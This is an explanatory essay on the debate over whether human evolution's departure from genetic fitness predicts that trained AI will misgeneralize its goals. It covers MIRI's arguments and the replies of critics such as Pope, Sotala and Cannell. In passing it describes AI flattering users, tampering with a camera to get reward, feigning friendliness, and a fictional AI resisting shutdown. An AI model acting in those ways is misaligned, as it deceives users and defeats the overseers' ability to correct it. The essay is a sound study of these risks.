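# Does human evolution show that AI will abandon the goals it is trained on?

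## Natural selection, gradient descent and the terms of the dispute

The argument from evolution concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Natural selection produced humans by favouring genes that left more copies of themselves, yet most people do not try to leave as many copies of their genes as they can. They use contraception, and they eat dessert when they are already full. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, take this as evidence that an AI trained towards a goal will not keep that goal once it is highly capable and working in new conditions. Their critics reply that selection and AI training differ in the respects that matter, so the human case provides little evidence about AI.

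Both sides take a good deal of biology and machine learning for granted, and they share a vocabulary that outsiders rarely know.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection is the change in gene frequencies that occurs because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Nobody directs it. A variant that helps its carriers raise slightly more surviving young becomes a little more common each generation, and after hundreds or thousands of generations nearly every member of the species may carry it.

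An animal's relatives carry many of the same genes, so counting only its own offspring doesn't fully measure how well its genes spread. Biologists therefore use inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), which also counts the animal's effect on the reproduction of relatives who share its genes. Suppose a rare variant inclines its carrier to give food to a full sibling. On average, the carrier then raises one fewer offspring and the sibling raises three more. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so the sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying the variant too. Weighted by that chance, the three extra offspring count as 1.5, which is more than the one lost, so the variant spreads. If the sibling raised only one more, the gain would be 0.5 and the variant would dwindle. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the general condition in 1964: helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness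 of the two animals, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises, and *c* is the number the helper loses.

The animal in this example needs only an inclination, not arithmetic, to feed the individuals it grew up with, who in most ancestral families were its siblings.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, turned this into a general principle by describing individual organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised fitness in past conditions, and organisms keep executing it whether or not it raises fitness today. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their reason, which is that selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behaviour to the situation it is in. Selection can only change which inclinations later generations inherit.

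Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the institute that became MIRI, explained the idea to a lay audience in a series of essays in 2007. One of them, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, uses taste buds as its example. Sugar and fat were critical but scarce fifty thousand years ago, and people who liked them and sought them out had more descendants. A taste bud is a molecular sensor wired to circuitry that reinforces behaviour, so someone who eats a sweet thing comes to want more things like it. In rich countries calories are now plentiful enough to do harm, and ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than any ancestral food did. Taste buds have stayed the same because overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have changed them much. Yudkowsky observed that a person deliberately maximizing IGF would never eat a cookie unless starving. The LessWrong Wiki entry adds that if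 taste buds really tracked fitness, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

Yudkowsky also distinguished a designer's purpose from the properties of the thing designed. A toaster does not contain its designer's intelligence, and it will not rebuild itself when someone tries to fit in a whole loaf. Similarly, a history of ancestors who ate and reproduced explains why taste buds exist, but a taste bud contains no record of that history and no representation of fitness.

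Animals do not want fitness itself because only humans can follow the long chain of causes that leads from an action to more offspring. A companion essay by Yudkowsky traces this chain for a squirrel that eats a nut. The squirrel digests the nut, stores some of it as fat, lives off the fat through the winter, finds a mate and has young that share half its genes. Hunger makes the squirrel eat even though it understands none of these steps.

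### Gradient descent

Engineers build a modern AI system by training a neural network rather than writing out what the system should do in each situation. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets. The standard method is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight in the direction that lowers the network's error.

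A network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to illustrate gradient descent. The network multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and *w* starts at 2. The network outputs 4, and the training program squares the gap of 2 to get an error of 4. It then calculates the slope, which is the rate at which the error changes as *w* changes. Here the slope is 2 × (4 − 6) × 2 = −8, so increasing *w* slightly would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the program raises *w* by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4, to 2.4. The output is now 4.8 and the squared error is 1.44. The next step takes *w* to 2.64, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the error is zero. In symbols, each step replaces *w* with *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error, usually called the loss, and η is the step size.

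Large networks have billions of weights. The program calculates a slope for each weight and adjusts them all slightly at the same time, many thousands of times. Measuring the error on all the data before every step would be too slow, so engineers use random samples. This version is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The loss may measure how badly a network predicts the next word of a text. In reinforcement learning, a related kind of training, the program adjusts the weights so that actions that earned a high reward become more likely.

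Selection and gradient descent both make small changes that tend to improve a score, and both can produce machinery that nobody planned or fully understands. They differ in what they change: gradient descent directly alters the numbers a network uses to compute, while selection alters genes, which guide the growth of brains that then learn.

### Objectives, values and levels of learning

The score that a training process pushes a system to improve is the training objective, also called the outer or base objective. What the trained system itself steers towards, its learned values, may be something else. (To speak of a network's values in this sense is to describe which outcomes its behaviour aims at. It implies nothing about feelings.)

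Engineers might train a delivery robot to reach the post room in office buildings where the post room is always behind a green door. A robot that heads for post rooms and a robot that heads for green doors would earn the same score in all of these buildings, so the engineers couldn't tell from the score which one they had made. If a customer then used the robot in a building where the green door leads to a broom cupboard, a robot that heads for green doors would go to the cupboard instead of the post room.

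The move to the new building is a distribution shift, a change between the situations in training and those that come later. If the robot heads for the green door, it has inner misalignment, a mismatch between the training objective and the learned values. The mismatch existed before the move, and the new building exposed it. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when the robot finds its way through unfamiliar corridors to the broom cupboard, because it competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A robot that got lost or drove into a wall would show a failure of ability, which is usually easier to notice and less worrying.

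Inner misalignment is also different from a badly chosen objective. If the engineers had rewarded the robot only for speed, it might have learned to value only speed. Its values would then match the objective, but the post would still go astray.

In the argument from evolution, inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) corresponds to the training objective, and human wants correspond to the learned values. The distribution shift is the change from ancestral life to a world with supermarkets and contraceptives. Much of the dispute is over whether these comparisons hold.

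The human case is further complicated because genes specify a brain that learns, rather than directly specifying what an adult wants. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who draws on neuroscience to think about future AI, describes the layers in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). When engineers train an AI to play Pac-Man, an outer algorithm (the training method) edits an inner algorithm (the player) to improve it. When the human brain evolved, natural selection was the outer algorithm and the brain was the inner one. However, a Pac-Man player may stop learning once its training ends, whereas a brain still has most of its learning to do at birth.

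Evolution and brains are therefore the standard case of two-level optimization, in which an outer search adjusts a process that then does its own learning. Within-lifetime learning is the learning that one brain does between birth and death. Inherited brain systems called reward circuitry guide much of it by reinforcing some experiences and discouraging others. The wiring behind the taste bud is one example. In this debate, "information bottleneck" means the limit on how much information a search process can put into what it builds. For evolution, the limit is the size of the part of the genome that affects the brain. An adult brain holds far more information than that, mostly from experience.

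### The people and the posts

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its mission, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, was to build safe advanced AI. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have since become the best-known advocates of the view that AI built by current methods will probably kill everyone. They and their critics have held most of this debate in posts on three connected discussion sites, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and little of it in academic journals. The posts often concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most fields at least as well as people.

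Byrnes's 2021 post came before the main exchange and was about how engineers would build AGI, a slightly different question. Byrnes expected them to write the learning algorithm themselves, and so compared the human genome to a program's source code and evolution to the engineers who write it.

On 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, several of which rest on the human departure from IGF. In the middle of the year Soares published *A central AI alignment problem*, which introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" for a fast, general rise in an AI's abilities during which its earlier good behaviour fails to carry over. Readers sometimes took the phrase to mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself again and again. Soares replied that this was only one way a sharp left turn could happen, since humans had surpassed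 the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

The most persistent critic has been Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher. Pope and Alex Turner developed shard theory, an account of how human values form from rewarding experiences and how developers might guide a similar process in AI. Pope's first post on the subject, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment*, appeared on 13 August 2022 and recommended within-lifetime learning as a better comparison. In October, Soares published *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. He wanted readers to separate two claims they had been conflating. The first, which he hoped nobody would dispute, was that people trade IGF off against other things they value. The second was that an AI that cared about human goods only as much as people care about IGF would bring about a bad future.

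*Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023) is a chatroom conversation that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had with Yudkowsky in 2022. Alexander asked why Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn only not to get caught stealing, rather than to develop a real aversion to stealing, as most children do. Yudkowsky cited the information bottleneck in his answer.

Pope returned to the subject on 21 March 2023 with *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless. He estimated the chance of doom at around 5%. Three weeks later, he moved from values to abilities in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He traced humanity's sudden rise to culture, which let each generation pass on part of what it had learned. The post won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a contest run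 by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The contest drew 135 entries, according to Jason Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023).

The prize, announced on 29 September 2023, prompted more debate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said he wrote *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) because of the prize, and Pope replied in a comment longer than the post. Late that year, Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment* counted the human species as a success by the standard of fitness, and a post by Kaj Sotala argued that fitness measures the strength of selection and was never a target.

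Byrnes later revisited these posts and some newer ones in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, and Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book relied on parables and analogies instead of evidence. Byrnes still thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he describes himself as mostly pessimistic, so the participants do not divide neatly into optimists who reject the analogy and pessimists who accept it.

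## The argument from evolution as MIRI researchers put it

Yudkowsky and Soares have argued from human evolution many times and in varying words. Their fullest statements are in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, in Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*, and in the book they wrote together, which has a long online supplement. In outline, the argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF).
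2. Humans can now understand IGF, and they do not pursue it.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in whatever produced that result.

MIRI researchers conclude that an AI's trained values will stop producing the behaviour its developers wanted once the AI is highly capable and its conditions change. As with the delivery robot, the mismatch would already exist during training.

### The premises in MIRI's own texts

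Premise 2 mentions understanding because Soares, who calls human evolution "the central analogy", argues that humans came to understand IGF without adopting it as their aim. Ancestral apes could not reason about IGF, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans can reason about it, yet they invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food and told them to calculate IGF instead. Soares expects that, by default, whatever makes other minds intelligent will likewise not make them care about their developers' objectives.

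In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares supports premise 2 with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that does the same work for survival more efficiently, and to adjust your attractiveness to mates so that it doesn't fall. Someone who wanted to maximize IGF would accept. They would also welcome being killed and replaced by an entity that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find both offers abhorrent. Most parents would also still love their children if the children moved to silicon bodies and no longer had genomes. These examples concern what people want and don't show how well people spread their genes.

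In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not give the AI an internal representation of that function that it then pursues in new environments. He generalizes from human evolution, in which natural selection applied an exact, simple criterion and still produced people who want other things.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that humans departed from IGF near the end of a 50,000-year rise, rather than when they took up farming about 40,000 years in. They departed from it when contraception and other new technology arrived, very quickly by the standards of natural selection. By then people also reflected on themselves more, and culture shaped them more. Yudkowsky infers that many of the conditions that keep an AI well behaved could fail at about the same time, after a long period in which nothing seemed wrong.

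He also expects some readers to reject premise 3 because, for example, gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck than evolution. He answers that humans are the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and that these readers prefer evidence from cases where that didn't happen. This is a reason to take the human case seriously, but it doesn't explain why the difference in bottlenecks wouldn't matter.

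According to the LessWrong post *IABIED Book Review*, the 2025 book gives the argument as a story in which two aliens try to predict what humans will want after they have evolved. One expects humans to care only about IGF, and so to eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce offspring. The other expects them to have a collection of drives that merely went along with IGF in the past. The second alien turns out to be right, as humans go on to invent sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what benefited them became a large one after a technological upgrade.

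The book's supplement explains more fully than the earlier texts why selection produces such drives. Its page *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of squirrels that hoard nuts. A squirrel would need a far more sophisticated brain to hoard as part of a plan to spread its genes, and squirrels had to survive winters before any such brain existed. A slight urge to hide nuts helped immediately, so selection favoured it. Such urges can be crude. Beavers, for example, plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore leaks they can see if experimenters have silenced them.

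Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also strengthens whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour now. Their example is flattery. Training often rewarded chatbots for pleasing users, and the chatbots seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter, which does harm when a user is close to psychosis. The training data did not distinguish helping people from getting people to say they had been helped. Premise 3 then becomes the more specific claim that selection and gradient descent both tend to find the easiest mechanism that works.

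Barnett and colleagues complained about missing evidence. S.K., who annotated their essay, replied that flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o is the kind of easily learned proxy the argument predicts. This is at least a real case from AI, but a tendency to please people is hardly an alien motive, and rewarding approval could produce flattery without any gap between the training objective and the learned values.

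In the supplement's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the two processes differ. Selection has to work through a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent has a much wider information bottleneck. They think this difference makes matters worse. They argue that our ancestors needed to look friendly, and that genes could achieve this more simply by making them real friends than by encoding a complete guide to deception. A network has room for a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so training can make it look friendly without making it friendly. Premise 3 therefore relies on a partial resemblance, in which training produces unintended drives as selection did but lacks the conditions that made humans kind. Both claims could be true, but combining them requires an account of which features of selection produced the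 unintended drives and which produced the kindness.

### A counterexample and two forecasts

People who cite the human case may be making any of three claims, and the claims need different amounts of support.

The weakest claim is that humans are a counterexample to the rule that training hard on X yields a mind that wants X. If the rule is meant to cover every kind of optimization, premises 1 and 2 are enough to refute it, because a single exception would. Someone who believes the rule only for gradient descent can accept everything about humans and still keep it. A stronger claim, the mismatch forecast, is that an AI trained by current methods will probably end up with learned values that differ from its training objective. This needs premise 3 and some reason to think that the human outcome was typical. The strongest claim, the catastrophe forecast, is that humanity will lose its future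 because of the mismatch. This requires further premises about how much harm a mismatch does, how powerful the AI becomes and whether anyone can correct it in time.

In item 16, Yudkowsky first uses the human case as a counterexample to proposals that assume optimizing for a simple concept gives perfect inner alignment on it. He then makes the mismatch forecast, saying there are "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". In his central-analogy paragraph, Soares moves directly to the mismatch forecast, writing that good behaviour "predictably" fails to carry over.

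Soares makes the catastrophe forecast in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, but calls it less obvious than the fact that people do not maximize IGF. He argues that small mismatches grow when someone optimizes hard, because the best outcomes by two similar standards can then be very different. This is his reply to the objection that many people love children and want to have them, which might be close enough to IGF. He imagines an AI that invents "goodness-condoms", which would let it satisfy its own aims without producing anything humans value, much as contraception lets people have sex without reproducing.

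The book makes the mismatch and catastrophe forecasts together. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* explains how both can be true by comparing them to a lottery, where nobody knows the winning number but anyone with a ticket can be confident of losing. The comparison works only if acceptable values are as rare among the values an AI might acquire as winning tickets are in a lottery. The review lists three beliefs behind the book's pessimism: that training is imprecise, that human values are a tiny and fragile target, and that alignment shares the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Evolution mainly supports the first of these.

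*AGI Ruin* also gives reasons other than evolution for predicting disaster. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining resources and removing threats, and that people must get alignment right on the first attempt with a system able to kill them. He says most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. He also sets a low standard for success, since he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI could meet that standard even if its values differed from its training objective, so the mismatch he predicts would not necessarily lead to catastrophe.

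### The theoretical reasons behind the forecast

Yudkowsky's theoretical reasons do not depend on the example of humans. One of them, in item 16, concerns the order in which a search finds solutions. An optimization process with limited resources settles on something that works rather than examining every possible mind and picking the best. Yudkowsky expects the first systems that work to lack the intended goal, as the nut-hoarding squirrel does.

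In item 17, Yudkowsky adds that developers can score what a system does but have no general method for putting a particular goal inside it or checking that the goal is there. According to item 19, even a system that learned to want exactly what its training measured might not want the right thing, because training measures sense data and rewards rather than the world. An AI that wanted its camera to show a happy crowd could get this by tampering with the camera. Yudkowsky grants that humans came to care at least partly about things in the world, but he regards this as an accident that nobody knows how to repeat.

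In item 21, Yudkowsky explains why abilities might carry over to new conditions when values do not. If the delivery robot that heads for green doors has a false belief about where a corridor leads, it will get lost, its score will drop, and gradient descent will correct whatever caused the error. But having the wrong goal doesn't lower its score during training, so gradient descent doesn't correct it. He says reality "hits back" against false beliefs, but not against values that happen to fit the training cases. He thinks this is why humans could reach the Moon while no longer aiming at IGF.

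An obvious remedy is to add buildings where the green door leads to a cupboard, so that the two goals earn different scores. Yudkowsky replies in items 10 to 12 that the situations that matter most are those in which an AI could really kill or deceive its operators, and nobody can safely train an AI by letting it do so and marking the result as wrong. Good behaviour therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to dangerous ones. How serious this problem is depends on whether safe training can teach values that apply more widely, which can't be determined from the human case without evidence about trained networks.

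Item 22 gives another reason for the difference, which is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core and alignment has no equivalent. Soares pictures good reasoning as a well into which many different kinds of training will push a system. Similarly, people who count apples and people who count coins end up with the same rules of arithmetic. But the goal that the reasoning serves is what he calls a free parameter, and nothing draws it towards the goal the developers intended.

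Soares illustrates the result with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI in video games to follow objectives they describe in English, to let certain characters remove it from play, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. They conclude that alignment was easy. When the AI becomes far more capable, it begins to resist being shut down, because it could not achieve its goals if it were shut down. This story goes beyond the analogy with humans. In the condom example, an old drive continues in new conditions, whereas OpenMind's AI loses a trained habit that conflicts with its other aims.

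Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky thinks the problem is insoluble. Soares concedes that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee these difficulties and change their training methods, but he doubts that current proposals make good use of this advantage. In the supplement's *Human Values Are Contingent*, he and Yudkowsky write that many lines of evidence suggest that the problem is hard, and that researchers could probably make it more solvable if they had many decades and unlimited retries.

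### Both sides in dialogue

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* (2024) is a dialogue between Doomimir, who takes MIRI's side, and Simplicia, who thinks present methods are working. Doomimir says that human evolution refutes the "naïve mirroring expectation", the idea that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward. Simplicia agrees, having never believed it, but argues that "We train for X and get X" can still be a sound step in a plan, depending on X and on the training.

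Her favourite evidence is a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Researchers examined its workings and found that it had learned a real algorithm for modular addition. Doomimir accepts that if a very short program does such sums correctly for inputs up to some huge number, it would probably handle larger inputs correctly too. But he thinks this is specific to that task and that way of searching, and gives no reason to expect an AI to adopt its trainers' hopes.

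They then turn to selective breeding. Simplicia points out that people have bred loyal dogs, and expects that dogs bred for both intelligence and friendliness would stay roughly friendly even as they became smarter than us. Doomimir counters that when experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects ate larvae instead of breeding less. Similarly, breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia thinks a careful breeder could have predicted the aggression, since a hen can lay the most eggs in its coop by bullying the others.

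Simplicia also thinks AI developers have far more control than selection had. Selection favored genes that spread, regardless of how an animal spread them. Developers can specify billions of inputs along with the outputs they want, which rules out many of the strange drives that would satisfy a looser criterion. Doomimir replies that chatbots seem good because their training optimized them for seeming good, and that ancestral humans would likewise have looked like devoted maximizers of inclusive genetic fitness. Simplicia doubts this, because aliens who studied those humans closely could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. If she is right, the mismatch between human goals and genetic fitness was predictable, and developers who can predict a similar mismatch in AI have some chance of preventing it.

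Their last disagreement is about the forecast of catastrophe. Doomimir supposes that a survivable future requires getting 100 bits of information into an AI's goals. Each bit halves the possibilities, so a goal chosen at random would qualify about once in 10³⁰ tries, and making an AI behave somewhat more like a human might supply only a few of the bits. He compares this to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays by training a simple text generator on the surviving ones. The 100-bit figure is his assumption and does not come from human evolution. Simplicia suspects that more goals would qualify, and asks how much it would matter if a plausible reconstruction of the plays were not exactly right.

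## Whether humans missed a target that evolution set

Kaj Sotala rejects premise 1, arguing that selection never optimized for fitness. Jacob Cannell accepts that selection optimized for fitness but argues that humans have done extraordinarily well by that measure. These objections can't both be right, but either would weaken the argument from evolution, which depends on humans having missed a target that evolution set.

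### Absolute and relative fitness

Biologists use "fitness" for more than one quantity, and people in this debate have sometimes misunderstood each other because of it. The absolute fitness of a type of organism is the average number of offspring each member leaves in the next generation. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* explains that this is the quantity that matters for extinction, because it predicts whether the type will grow or shrink in number. Relative fitness compares two types and predicts which will make up a growing share of the population.

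Sotala's example is the peppered moth, which has pale and dark forms. Suppose every moth that breeds has 300 offspring, and 1% of pale moths' offspring survive to breed. Pale moths then have an absolute fitness of 3. In a city black with soot, birds find dark moths harder to see, so 1.33% of dark moths' offspring survive and their fitness is 4. If the two forms start in equal numbers, dark moths make up 88% of the population after seven generations.

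Now suppose a disease kills nine-tenths of the survivors of both types. Absolute fitness falls to 0.3 for pale moths and 0.4 for dark ones, and both types decline toward extinction. But dark moths are still a third fitter than pale ones, so their share grows as fast as before until the moths die out.

Population geneticists mostly work with relative fitness. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* describes the standard model for an asexual population. If a type has share *p* of the population and relative fitness *w*, its share in the next generation is *pw*/*w̄*, where *w̄* is the population's average relative fitness. The formula does not include the population's size. For example, if half the moths in a population are dark, with a relative fitness of 4/3, and the rest are pale, with a relative fitness of 1, the average is 7/6 and the dark share rises to 4/7, or 57%.

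### Whether fitness is a target or a measurement

Sotala thinks people who call fitness the objective of selection are confusing a measurement with an aim. He imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and starts with 100 moths. Of their copies of a colour gene, 60% are a "light" version and 40% are a "dark" version. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If each chosen moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each light copy in the starting population leaves 45 copies on average and each dark copy leaves 32.5.

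The light version is therefore fitter. But the breeder wanted pale moths, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured them. Whatever a breeder selects for has the highest fitness by definition. Sotala argues that the same is true when birds do the selecting.

In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Soot made dark moths fitter in English cities, and cleaner air later made pale ones fitter again. Some bacteria produce a poison and its antidote, which helps them while most of their neighbours lack the antidote. Once only resistant bacteria remain, the poison wastes energy and selection favours those that stop making it. The antidote then becomes wasteful too, and after it has disappeared, producing the poison helps again.

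Selection does not reliably raise average fitness either. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trunks spread. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade one another and use energy to grow wood that they could have used to grow fruit, so they leave fewer offspring than the bushes did. According to Paternotte (2020), in *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, the environment would have to be fixed for R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem to imply that selection always raises average fitness, as many people thought it did. But an organism's environment includes the rest of its population, which selection changes.

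Biologists have also tried to prove that individuals behave as if they were maximizing inclusive fitness. Alan Grafen showed that this is approximately true when the effects of several helpers on one animal add up. That condition fails when, for example, two helpers can drive off a predator together but not separately. Paternotte finds no guarantee that the result holds in general.

Premise 1 is therefore inexact if it means that selection steadily pushed our ancestors towards a maximum. But the argument from evolution only requires a consistent criterion for which genes spread, and a commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that there is one. Selection favoured dark wings when they helped moths survive and breed, and stopped when they didn't, so survival and reproduction describe what selection favoured better than any list of colours does. The breeder's case is different because the preference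 for pale wings came first and determined which moths reproduced.

Another commenter observed that selection can favour conditional traits, such as growing thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat. "Do whatever spreads your genes here" is a very broad conditional trait, and selection would favour it everywhere if it had no drawbacks. But it would require a large brain that uses a lot of energy, and a concept of IGF that no ancestral human had.

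Sotala also contrasts the changing demands of selection with AI training, where engineers who want a network to classify pictures reward the same thing throughout. The first commenter replied that the objective also changes in reinforcement learning with several agents. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against versions of itself. A tactic that beats weak early versions earns reward, but it loses once the opponents have learned to defend against it.

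Sotala answered that training always rewards AlphaGo for winning and only the tactics change, whereas selection may favour a poison at one time and its absence at another. But the poison can equally be called a tactic, and leaving more copies is then the equivalent of winning. Both criteria stay constant when described generally and change when described in detail, so this difference does not defeat the analogy. Sotala's better point is that every reward pushed AlphaGo towards winning positions, while humans acquired a mixture of drives, some of which, like the desire for children, serve reproduction much more directly than others, like the desire to make art.

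Sotala draws an optimistic lesson from this mixture. Selection favoured people who cared about their children, and people still care about them. If training an AI to care about human welfare is like that, its values might last even better than ours have, since it would have fewer competing drives. But Sotala is using hindsight to identify the trait that selection favoured. Someone could likewise say that training the delivery robot favoured heading for green doors, and that the robot was still doing so when it drove into the broom cupboard and failed to deliver the engineers' post.

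Sotala agrees that a drive can persist after it stops having the effect that selection favoured it for, and that an AI's behaviour might likewise depart from what its developers intended. But he denies that human evolution shows the departure will be large enough to make the original goal unrecognizable.

### Cannell's claim that evolution solved alignment

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he estimates that humans score more than 10,000. Humans have spent thousands of years remaking the world for their own purposes, and there are now vastly more copies of their genes. Cannell infers that any gap between those purposes and fitness did little damage. He thinks Soares criticizes one component of a system and overlooks the record-breaking success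 of the whole.

Cannell would count it as a failure of alignment if a species became intelligent and then died out because it lost interest in reproducing. He points out that archaeologists have found no ruined cities built by dinosaurs or elephants. But one commenter noted that they would also find none if human-like intelligence were very rare. Cannell also acknowledges a bias, since only a species that had survived could look for the ruins. Humans are therefore the only known case, and they have not failed so far.

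TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that Cannell used the wrong measure of success. Selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, whether or not the total number of copies rises. TekhneMakre imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, while each copy also makes the whole species reproduce slightly less.

Let *p* be the share of the population that carries A. Suppose each carrier leaves 1.05(1 − 0.1*p*) offspring on average, and each non-carrier leaves 1 − 0.1*p*.

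| Share carrying A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.974 |
| Close to 100% | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.945 |

Carriers always do 5% better than non-carriers, so A always spreads, going from 1% of the population to 99% in about 190 generations. The population shrinks throughout. Once everyone carries A, it shrinks by 5.5% a generation, halving roughly every 12 generations.

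TekhneMakre's gene B does the reverse. If its carriers leave 5% fewer offspring than their neighbours, selection within the population eliminates B, even if a population made up entirely of carriers would grow by 4.5% a generation. If selection were a search for the largest number of gene copies, it would keep B and discard A. Traits like A do occur in nature, as when trees outcompete bushes and then bear less fruit.

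Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species. A species is divided into many local populations that exchange few members, so a population in which A becomes common may die out and leave its territory to neighbours without A. He cited the defences that organisms have evolved against stretches of DNA that copy themselves at their host's expense. Another commenter thought TekhneMakre's criterion had absurd results, because it would give a perfect score to a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten while raising its own share to 100%.

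Selection between groups can work as Cannell describes, but only if groups carrying A die out faster than migrants spread A to new groups. TekhneMakre answered that nearly all the selection that built complicated organs such as the brain happened within gene pools. In the example of the shrinking species, the gene really would spread that way, and a description of selection has to allow for it, so the example is less damaging than it looks. A third commenter told the person who had raised the example that a simulation or argument showing B becoming common would be a reason to change sides.

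Cannell's main reply was that the choice of score doesn't matter, because humans do well on any reasonable one. TekhneMakre thought this amounted to picking an extreme outcome of a search and then claiming the search had been for that outcome all along. They continued the argument in a written dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023).

Much of the dialogue is about whether to judge individuals or the species. Cannell considers individual failures irrelevant because in many species only a small fraction of animals reproduce, and selection works by discarding the rest. TekhneMakre replies that it matters why someone leaves no children. A person who could easily have had them and chose not to was trying to do something other than reproduce, which is what premise 2 asserts.

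TekhneMakre also argued that population growth was a by-product of technology, which people developed for their own reasons. Technology made humans powerful, and a powerful species temporarily has more copies of its DNA. Many people, including TekhneMakre, hope to eventually replace DNA altogether. Cannell called this argument circular because it treats a prediction that evolution will fail as evidence that it already has. He is right that the prediction isn't an observation, but people's stated wishes are, and they are evidence of what people value even if nobody ever fulfils them.

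TekhneMakre eventually gave up the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, arguing that evolution is not an agent and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre replaced it with "selection-misalignment", in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces a planner that pursues another. Neither Sotala's objection nor Cannell's refutes this version, because it does not require selection to have preferences and is consistent with a large human population.

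### What people would choose

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares supports premise 2 with offers that a fitness maximizer would accept and most people would refuse. Commenters tested each offer.

One person suspected that people refuse to exchange their enjoyment of beauty for a more efficient module because brain surgery sounds frightening. She proposed a pill that would make people crave exactly the foods their bodies need, and expected most people to take it. Another person replied that he would gladly take it to lose weight and live longer, but had not thought about having more children. She later withdrew her claim that some humans optimize for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF).

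The example of children who move to silicon bodies is less decisive. Alex Turner objected in the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that inclusive genetic fitness is not defined precisely enough. Every past human lineage that passed on its characteristics did so through DNA, so the history of selection fits "spread your DNA" and "spread the information in your DNA" equally well. Parents who would still love a child without a genome have rejected only the first, narrower aim. Soares accepts that no fact settles which of the two was evolution's target, but the ambiguity doesn't reassure him. He argues that an AI might likewise conclude that human wishes were too incoherent to count as clear goals, and that it need not care about them even if they were clear.

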